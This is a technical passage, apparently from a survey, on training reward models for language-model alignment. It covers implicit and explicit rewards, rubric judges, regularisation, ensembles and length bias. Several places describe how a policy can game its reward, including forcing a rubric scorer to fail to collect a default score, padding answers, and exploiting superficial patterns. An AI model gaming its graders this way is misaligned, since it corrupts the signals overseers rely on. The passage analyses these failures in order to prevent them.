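The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the first term alone ranks the responses. The first term is the implicit reward of the language model π, whereas a reward model with a linear head outputs an explicit reward. The implicit reward is positive for responses that are more likely under π than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less likely.

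Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. But implicit reward models often ranked unseen responses less accurately in earlier studies, and Razin and colleagues tried to explain why.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank responses correctly without learning to write correct ones. This refutes one popular explanation, which was that raising the reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it, so the model must learn to write correct answers, which is often harder than recognising them. Multiplying the probabilities of all correct responses by exp(δ/β) and rescaling gives every correct response a reward δ higher than every incorrect one. If δ equals β and the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new policy ranks every correct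 response above every incorrect one but still answers correctly fewer than three times in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a network of points) that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be hard. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. On 200 new graphs, the explicit model distinguished valid from invalid routes with 0.980 accuracy, and the implicit model with 0.993. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them itself, even for the graphs it had trained on.

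### How an update affects other responses

Razin and colleagues instead trace the difference to how learning from one comparison changes the rewards of other responses. They first analyse training in which the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit model, one training step changes the reward of a new response by

η · (1 − σ(d)) · h_new · ( h_preferred − h_rejected )

where η is the learning rate and 1 − σ(d) is the weight from the Bradley-Terry gradient. The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through the hidden state. Since pretrained networks tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain too.

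An implicit reward model's scores depend directly on the specific words in a response. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and it answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "sure" with 0.2, "no" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1. A rater prefers "yes" to "no", so the training step raises the output layer's score for "yes" by a small amount c and lowers the score for "no" by c. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, each log-probability also falls by the probability-weighted average change in score, 0.5c − 0.2c = 0.3c.

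| Answer | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +c | +0.7c |
| no | −c | −1.3c |
| sure | 0 | −0.3c |
| never | 0 | −0.3c |

"Sure" means nearly the same as "yes", but its reward falls and does not rise relative to that of "never". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses with fixed hidden states, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can correctly rank a pair like "sure" and "never" if the hidden states for "sure" and "yes" are similar.

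With longer responses, every token in the new response interacts with every token in the training pair. When a position in the preferred response and a position in the new one have similar hidden states, the new response gains reward if the next tokens are identical but can lose reward if they differ, especially if each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms often meet that condition, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the response that raters preferred.

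The researchers observed this when they trained all the weights. They gave four small language models 80 statements to agree or disagree with. The preferred responses all expressed agreement in one of four fixed phrasings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. They almost always ranked disagreement above agreement, whereas models that had simply failed to learn what agreement means would have been right about 50% of the time.

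### Paraphrase, translation and new domains

The differences are smaller on real preference data, which are more varied. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chatbot responses, and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on new pairs.

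| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| Chat | Chat, translated into Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Chat | Code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
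| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Mathematics, RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Code | 0.604 | 0.740 |

Explicit models did better on chat responses, whether in the original wording, paraphrased or translated. The gap was largest when models were trained on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other. Explicit models ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly, while implicit models did little better than chance. The researchers treat the switch between datasets as a change of wording within the same subject, which under their theory should hurt implicit models.

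The theory does not explain the results for new subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work. Implicit models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on code and on one of the mathematics datasets, where explicit models barely beat chance. Implicit models trained on mathematics also did better on code. So explicit models are the safer choice when a policy will rephrase familiar kinds of answers, but the experiments give no general reason to prefer them on unfamiliar tasks.

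The researchers also tested two other explanations for the gap. The first is that an implicit reward depends on hidden states throughout the response, whereas a linear head reads only the last one. Training explicit models on all the hidden states did not remove the gap. The second is that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, but dropping the reference policy did not remove the gap either.

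The training sets were smaller than the tens of thousands of comparisons or more that developers commonly use. But two models that start from the same network and differ only in the formula that produces the reward can fit the same data almost perfectly and still differ by ten percentage points in accuracy on new pairs from the same source.

### Reward models that write a judgement

A third kind of reward model keeps the language model's output layer and uses it to generate a verdict. In the simplest version, developers append a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the prompt and response. The reward is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Training raises that probability for preferred responses and raises the probability of "No" for rejected ones, much like the plain classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested. Razin and colleagues found that these models, like those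 with a linear head, generalized better to paraphrases than implicit reward models did.

Most generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict or a score. This lets the model choose criteria that suit the prompt. It might judge one pair of programs on their logic and another on their comments. A reward model with a linear head has to make this choice within a single pass through the network.

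Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on human comparisons. The model reads two responses, writes a critique, picks the response it judges better, and receives a reward if its choice matches the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this reward supervises only the verdict. The method assumes that a model that learns to reach correct verdicts will also learn to reason well about the responses.

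That assumption is weak because a verdict has only two values, so a model that ignores its own critique and guesses will be right half the time. A critique also earns full reward if it praises the better program for its layout and overlooks the bug in the other one. A model that learns to judge this way could score well on familiar pairs but fail once a policy starts writing well-presented programs with bugs.

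One remedy is to check the reasoning too. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun describes using a second model to find correct verdicts that rest on flawed logic and reduce the reward for them. In a test lasting 200 training steps, policies did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark with this check than without it.

*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a more detailed check. One language model is given the task and both responses, but not the human label or any critique, and lists one to five decisive points that a good critique should address. Another model then compares the critique with this list, with the critique's final choice removed so that it cannot influence the assessment. A program turns the result into an F1 score, which falls when a critique misses points or makes wrong ones. The remaining weakness is that the list omits any bug the first model overlooks.

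### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric states the criteria before anyone judges the response. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to grade essays and give feedback, defines a rubric as a set of yes-or-no items with positive weights. Suppose a programming rubric gives a weight of 3 to working code, 1 to readability and 1 to a clear explanation, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. A readable, well-explained program with a bug then gets a reward of 0.4, while a working program that is hard to read and poorly explained gets 0.6.

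Items can also have graded scores. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for creative and other open-ended writing, a language model gives each item an integer score up to that item's maximum. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the maxima, so scores of 7 out of 10, 3 out of 5 and 4 out of 5 give 14/20, or 0.7. If the scoring fails, the response receives a default reward of 0.4. This keeps training running, but a policy could benefit from making the scorer fail whenever its response would otherwise score below 0.4.

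A Bradley-Terry model is used to estimate from people's choices how much accuracy matters relative to readability, whereas whoever writes a rubric sets those weights in advance. Adding up the rubric items also assumes that strength on one can make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate, which is doubtful for code that does not run.

The units change as well, from units of rater noise for Bradley-Terry rewards to a scale of 0 to 1 for rubric rewards. With β = 1, the closed-form policy could therefore increase the probability ratio of a perfect response to a worthless one by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, compared with the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the factor could reach about 22,000. Developers have to account for this narrower reward range when they choose β.

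Writing a rubric for each prompt by hand would be slow, so developers often have a language model do it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains such a model on pairs of research reports that people have compared. The model writes several candidate rubrics for a question, and a second language model applies each one to both reports. A rubric earns a reward if it ranks the report that people preferred higher. It also earns rewards for correct formatting and for its quality as judged by a language model, but only the first reward comes from human judgements. The model learns which criteria to write from these comparisons, so the method still depends on raters having chosen well.

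Applying a rubric reliably is an additional skill. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex instructions and structured output. The researchers therefore trained the scorer before training a policy. They rewarded it for valid formatting and for matching the median score that several leading models gave each sample response on each rubric item. They did not supervise the scorer's written reasoning. The median removes one model's isolated mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the models share.

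Generating text also takes much more computation than reading one hidden state. *AgentOmnia* (2026) calls generative reward computation a main bottleneck in large-scale training with rubrics. Its system sends each result to a fixed rule, a rubric or both, and uses a language model as a fallback when a rule fails to run.

### What developers reported in 2026

Three technical reports from Chinese developers describe different combinations of these methods. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) combines three kinds of reward for general tasks. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models, which directly score a finished response, are efficient and consistent, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores vary more because each depends on a sampled critique, and two critiques of the same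 response can lead to different scores.

StepFun scores responses with programs or other verifiers where it can check the answers, and with a generative reward model where it can't. For *Step 3.5 Flash*, this model reasons about a response, compares it with a fixed reference, and outputs its confidence that the response is better than the reference. StepFun trains the model on human-style preference pairs with a loss much like that of a scalar reward model. It then converts the confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, so the reward still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption even though the model writes out its reasoning.

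Using a win rate as the reward also changes the spacing between scores. When a response's score rises from equal to the reference's to 2 points above it, its win rate increases from 50% to 88%. Another 2 points add only 10 percentage points, so the policy earns little extra reward for improving responses that already beat the reference comfortably. StepFun also gives zero reward to responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, whatever their win rate.

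For research reports, StepFun's rubric judge marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partially satisfied" marks often disagreed with experts' preferences, so the developers converted the three marks into two before training. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that this change gave clearer signals and faster progress towards behaviour that experts prefer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from the original design by dropping scalar reward models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy acts as the generative reward model and judges responses using rubrics. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judging, so one network learns to write and evaluate at the same time. The company says this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

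With so few annotations, the scores depend more on the network's existing knowledge and preferences. The preference for "Freedom" or "Love" was present in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma before any reward training, so a judge built on either could start with the same leaning, though Christian and colleagues did not test generative judges. A policy that judges its own work may also overlook the same bug when writing a program and when evaluating it. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment gives some reason for optimism, since a model could recognise correct answers that it could not write, but it had learned to do so from 1,000 correctly labelled examples.

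## Regularising the reward model

Developers can also regularise the reward model, which means limiting how closely it fits its training data so that it scores new responses more reliably. They do this before policy training begins, and it is separate from the KL penalty, which acts on the policy.

### One comparison

Suppose the data consist of a single pair of responses, and the rater preferred the first. Let d be the first response's reward minus the second's. An unregularised Bradley-Terry fit would increase d without limit.

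Adding a squared penalty changes the loss to

−log σ(d) + 0.05 d²

Its derivative is zero where 1 − σ(d) = 0.1 d, which gives d ≈ 1.63. The model then predicts that raters would choose the first response 84% of the time. Developers can instead soften the label, counting the rater's choice as 0.9 of a vote for the first response and 0.1 for the second:

−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.9, so d = ln 9, or about 2.20.

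Both answers come from the same label, so they differ only because the methods make different assumptions about the true reward. The squared penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any label, that true differences are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 10. About two thirds of pairs would then differ by less than 3.2 points. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) similarly interprets weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of a network's parameters, as an assumption that the parameters are normally distributed around zero. The paper's own method penalises distance from the fine-tuned language model's weights, which assumes that a good reward model is close to that language model. Softened labels assume that every label has a one in ten chance of pointing the wrong way, however obvious the choice was.

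These assumptions matter even with many labels. The table shows the fitted reward difference for one label, and for unlimited labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model on pairs with true reward differences of 1 and 2.

| Restraint | One label | True difference 1 | True difference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Penalty of 0.05 d², added once | 1.63 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Penalty of 0.05 d², added for every label | 1.63 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
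| Labels of 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.42 |

A penalty added once to the total loss, like a prior belief, has less influence as labels accumulate, but a penalty added for every label keeps its influence, as does label softening. The per-label penalty and label softening also shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones, so developers cannot fully undo the distortion by lowering β.

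### Stopping early

The simplest way to keep the scores from growing too far apart is to stop training early. If gradient descent acts directly on the score difference d with a learning rate of 0.1, d takes about 57 steps to reach 1.63, about 102 to reach 2.20 and about 1,500 to reach 5. Developers often stop training a reward model after one epoch, or one pass through the data.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows why regularisation helps, using an example of three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. C has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison, and if it does, the unregularised fit puts C infinitely far above A. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then always gives C, although A is the best response.

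After a single gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose B and C are equally good, and A beat B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons but lost its only comparison with C. The totals are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B. A ranks first despite losing to C, because one comparison can move a score only a little. But B ends up far below C, because raters compared B more often. Early stopping therefore protects the policy from inflated scores on rarely compared responses, but the scores then partly measure how often a response was compared.

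### Labels that soften during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a method that allows longer training. After each epoch, it replaces every label y with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new y = (1 − w) · y + w · σ(d)

In the neural network experiments, w, the weight on the model's prediction, was 0.7. If the original label is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model predicts 0.2, the new label is 0.44, which slightly favours the response the rater rejected. The method therefore assumes that a partly trained model, which has learned from all the comparisons, is often a better guide than one rater's choice.

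For a single pair and small steps, updating the labels during training gives the same result as the squared penalty. The reward difference d rises in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction, and the label falls in proportion to the same gap. If the label starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every point that d rises from zero, the label and the prediction meet at 0.84, when d is 1.63. When raters compare the same pair many times, d moves much faster than the labels, so the predicted preference approaches the frequency with which raters chose each response. For rarely compared pairs, the difference stays near zero.

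The researchers tested reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, labelled by a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two epochs, while with iterative smoothing it kept falling until training converged. They then trained policies with PPO, using the checkpoint of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. Even with this early stopping, the gold reward fell within a few thousand steps for the ordinary reward model, but it kept rising for the smoothed one.

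Fixed label smoothing has a weaker record. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested it against the ordinary fit on 40,000 comparisons. Smoothing raised the average RewardBench score of a reward model built on Mistral 7B from 68.2 to 72.1, but lowered that of one built on Gemma 2B from 64.5 to 61.1.

### Centring the scores

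Some penalties act on the sum of two rewards instead of their difference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add

η · ( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )²

to the loss for each comparison, where η is a small positive number. Scores of 102 and 100 incur a large penalty, while scores of 1 and −1 incur none, though the difference is the same. The penalty thus fixes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave open for each prompt.

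The researchers needed this because they were combining several reward models. Suppose one model scores two responses 11 and 10, another scores them 0 and 1, and the combined score is the lower of the two. The second model's score is always lower, so the first model has no influence. After centring, the first model's scores are 0.5 and −0.5 and the second's are −0.5 and 0.5, so each model supplies the lower score for one response.

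Centring does not limit the gap between two responses' scores. In the one-pair example, scores of d/2 and −d/2 sum to zero however large d becomes, so this penalty alone would not stop d from diverging.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which pushes the total of all rewards in a training batch towards zero. The simplest such penalty is λS², where S is that total. Rewards for different prompts can still have different constants added to them, as long as these cancel out across the batch.

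Hong and colleagues did so because they found that Bradley-Terry training spreads the lengths (norms) of hidden states excessively, and they identify this spread as the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs. With a linear head, the reward equals the length of the hidden state, times the length of the head's weight vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. Training can therefore increase d by lengthening hidden states without pointing them in a more informative direction. With a head of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, lengthening the hidden state from 10 to 50 raises the reward from 1 to 5. The sum-to-zero penalty reduced the spread.

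The regularised reward models were over 5% more accurate than ordinary ones on RM-Bench, a test with difficult comparisons. After reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's responses were 40% shorter, and it had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge. The penalty's formula alone does not guarantee these gains, since the rewards in a batch can sum to zero however large the differences between them. The gains must therefore depend on how the penalty changes the network's training.

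Keeping a reward model's scores moderate tightens a theoretical limit on the harm its errors can do. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much true reward a policy can lose when one reward model replaces another. The bound is proportional to the typical difference between the two models' scores, multiplied by a constant that in the worst case is exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. At β = 1, that constant is about 55 when R is 2 and about 22,000 when R is 5. Actual losses may be far smaller, but when scores are extreme, the bound allows a small average error to cause a large loss.

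### Grades and margins

Raters can often state how strong a preference is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked them to grade each preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a magnitude m of 1, 2 or 3. The researchers compared two ways of using these grades:

- The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), which Meta introduced for Llama 2, keeps pushing hard until d exceeds m.
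- The scaled loss, −m log σ(d), counts a "much better" comparison as if it appeared three times.

Neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss has a finite optimum for a single pair. Adding the earlier penalty of 0.05 d² gives reward differences of 2.24, 2.90 and 3.58 for the three grades under the margin loss, and 1.63, 2.13 and 2.43 under the scaled loss. The margin loss assumes that the grades are distances in units of rater noise, so "much better" means a lead of at least three points, whereas the scaled loss assumes only that strong preferences deserve more weight.

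The researchers trained reward models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,766 comparisons. The scaled loss, which makes a weaker assumption than the margin loss, scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. The gap is modest, equivalent to roughly 36 of the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons. Yang and colleagues also found margins unreliable. With 40,000 training comparisons, adding a margin raised their Gemma reward model's RewardBench average from 64.5 to 66.1 but lowered their Mistral model's from 68.2 to 62.8.

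One likely difficulty is that raters disagree about the strength of a preference. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, which rose to 0.878 after the researchers filtered out the most divergent judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues use signs of strength only to rank comparisons within a group, such as those by one rater, rather than as distances, and train the reward model to reproduce that ranking. A comparison with no information about strength forms its own group and contributes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

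### Adding absolute ratings

A rating restrains the fit more directly because it gives each response its own target. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and the reward model learned these scores on a 0 to 4 scale. A regression reward model minimises the squared error (r(x, y) − rating)², which has a finite optimum even for one response. If the two responses in a pair are rated 4 and 3, adding their squared errors to the Bradley-Terry loss gives an optimal reward gap of d ≈ 1.23.

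Training on ratings also gives scores a consistent meaning across prompts. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, so developers can discard every response that scores below 2. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no such cutoff. But ratings are coarse, and raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

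Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of data in sequence, first training on ratings and then continuing with comparisons.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with the ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with the margin loss | 93.0 |
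| Ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on the ratings-only model that the second stage started from. Adding comparisons to the ratings therefore helped, but only when the loss used the strength of each preference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a reward model on comparisons and attribute ratings together. One network produces a shared representation of each response. One head uses it to compute a single reward for the Bradley-Terry loss, and another predicts ratings of several attributes. Because the two losses are added, the representation must retain the information needed to predict the attributes as well as to separate preferred from rejected responses. They report that the regression task makes the single reward harder to exploit on unfamiliar inputs,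 where existing methods struggled. The comparisons also improved the attribute scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Comparisons can therefore partly compensate for the small supply of detailed ratings, which take more work to collect.

### Preserving the ability to write

A new linear head starts with random weights, so its first updates can distort features that the language model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues counter this by keeping the original output layer alongside the reward head and training both on the same hidden states:

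total loss = (1 − a) · Bradley-Terry loss + a · text-generation loss

The simplest version of the second loss is −log σ( b · log π(y_w|x) ), where b is a positive constant. It falls as the network becomes more likely to generate the preferred response y_w to the prompt x. The hidden states must therefore remain useful for generating text while the reward head learns to score it. This approach assumes that features useful for generating text also help with scoring it.

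The researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2B on 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons. They tested accuracy on new pairs from the same source and on two other collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The ensemble combined three separately trained reward models.

| Method | Same source, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Same source, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
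| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The gain is small on familiar data and largest on HHH-Alignment. The method also needs fewer labels. A Mistral 7B reward model trained this way on 40,000 comparisons scored 78.3 on RewardBench, compared with 76.3 for the ordinary fit on 400,000. Freezing the pretrained network was much worse, with 63.8% accuracy on pairs from the same source, so the hidden states need to change.

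In a further test, the researchers trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then used the proxies for best-of-n sampling and PPO. When the 7-billion-parameter proxies chose among up to 405 responses, the average gold score rose by 1.5 with the regularised proxy and by 0.5 with the ordinary one. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early in training with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with the regularised ones. The regularised proxies also performed well when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. These comparisons may overstate the method's benefit, because the gold model was built on a Mistral 7B model. Keeping a Mistral proxy close to its pretrained features may also keep it close to the gold model, which would not help it match real people's preferences.

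Preserving pretrained features may also preserve a base model's unwanted values, a possibility that Christian and colleagues raised about this kind of loss.

*reWordBench* (2025) applies a narrower restraint by penalising the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Reward models trained this way were also more robust to input changes quite unlike paraphrasing, except on safety prompts, which the training data did not specifically cover. Policies aligned using these models produced better outputs, according to a language model judge.

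### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose scores developers combine into one. If the members make different mistakes, the others may still correctly score a response that one overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining k scores. In the table, four of five members give a faulty response a score of 1 and the fifth badly overrates it at 6, while all five give a sound response 1.5.

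| Rule | Formula | Faulty response | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/k) Σ rᵢ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | min rᵢ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The mean still ranks the faulty response above the sound one, but the two cautious rules reverse that order. Both rules are based on the assumption that disagreement between members is a sign of error.

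The researchers trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random initialisation of the reward head and the order of the data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. But with wrong labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, as the gold score eventually fell while the mean rose. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which significantly limited its performance.

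### Why the members share errors

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles whose members each started from a different one.

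All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed on the responses that a policy or best-of-n sampling selected. When one reward model picked the best of several summaries, models built on the same pretrained network also gave that summary high scores, while models from other pretraining runs gave it significantly lower ones. The gap remained in larger models.

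If training changed only the linear head, five heads on one pretrained network would all move towards the same direction, whatever their random starts, because the hidden states and comparisons determine that direction. Training the whole network allows more variation, but every member of the ensemble still starts from the same features. If those features represent a confident wrong answer much like a confident right one, all five members are likely to give the two similar scores.

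With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time when chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained models, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble sharing one pretrained network, and 85.3% on average when chosen by a single model. Each comparison was judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model that had not seen those data, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

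Even ensemble members with different pretraining runs made some of the same errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. The ensemble did not prevent this because its members all scored lists highly. They suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for borderline pairs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

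Monteiro Paes and colleagues later formalised this limit. Suppose developers independently train n reward models by the same process, varying only the random seeds, and average their scores. As n grows, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. Adding models therefore brings the policy closer to the ideal one if that average is right, but leads more reliably to a wrong policy if it isn't.

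Suppose each ensemble member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.8, for a total standard deviation of 1. Averaging five members reduces the total to about 0.70, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 0.62, but no number of members can reduce it below 0.6.

The later results therefore confirm that ensembles help but show that they don't solve the problem. These results probably differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because of the labels. Coste and colleagues simulated errors by flipping labels at random, which left no pattern to learn, whereas people's mistakes often follow one.

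### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models on every response costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead fine-tune several reward models and average their parameters, so that a single network does the scoring:

θ_average = (1/M) · (θ₁ + … + θ_M)

If the models differed only in their linear heads, averaging their weights would give exactly the mean of their scores. This is not guaranteed when the whole networks differ, and averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce meaningless scores. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are linearly mode connected, meaning that networks on the straight line between their parameters also perform well.

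That requirement limits what averaging can correct. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the most diverse ensembles had members from different pretraining runs, which weight averaging can't combine. An averaged network also gives only one score, so developers lose the disagreement between members that the cautious rules use.

### Errors that all the labels share

Random labelling errors mostly shrink the reward gaps and leave the order intact. If the better response should win 88% of comparisons and 30% of labels are flipped, it still wins about 65%. The fitted reward gap falls from 2 to about 0.63 but stays positive. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found this pattern after swapping labels in a large preference dataset. For a small reward model, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, yet accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped.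 With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so the damage could easily go unnoticed in a routine accuracy check. The scores also became more closely tied to response length as the labels got worse.

Regularisation suits errors that vary from label to label, because a regularised model is less likely to memorise them. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting and overoptimisation to this variance, but acknowledge that bias in the data may also contribute.

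No amount of regularisation removes a bias in the labels. Suppose 60% of raters overlook a bug and prefer a well-presented faulty program to a working one. An unregularised reward model then scores the faulty program 0.41 higher. A penalty of 0.05 d² per label, where d is the difference between the two scores, reduces this lead to 0.29, and smoothing the labels to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces it to 0.32. Early stopping also shrinks the lead without reversing it, and an ensemble trained on these labels averages models that all favour the faulty program. Ranking the working program higher requires new information, such as labels from raters who ran the code, or a correction for the specific bias.

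## Removing length, format and flattery from the reward

Developers can sometimes identify the feature that biases a reward model, such as an answer's length, its formatting or its agreement with the user. They can then try to remove that feature's influence on the reward while keeping the other information in the comparisons.

### How length enters the reward

Suppose every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one. Raters ignore length and always choose the better answer, but the long answer is better in 61% of pairs because thorough answers need more words. The reward model detects length perfectly, but it identifies the better answer only 80% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The best Bradley-Terry fit is then

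reward = 0.45 · (1 if the answer is long) + 1.39 · (1 if it looks like the better one)

Length gets a weight of log(0.61/0.39), or 0.45, and apparent quality gets log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, because the log-odds from independent clues add up. Length therefore earns a reward that no rater meant to give. If the reward model identified the better answer 95% of the time, the weight on apparent quality would rise to 2.94, but the weight on length would still be 0.45.

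The length weight makes the model's predictions on the original data more accurate. It does harm once a policy trains against it, because the policy can raise its reward by padding any answer without improving it, and length then stops being a sign of quality. Under the closed-form policy, padding multiplies an answer's odds relative to the short version by 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 88 at β = 0.1.

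This is a spurious correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls such correlations "inductive biases". But the length weight in the example comes from the data, not from an inductive bias in the usual sense, such as the values a reward model inherits from its base model.

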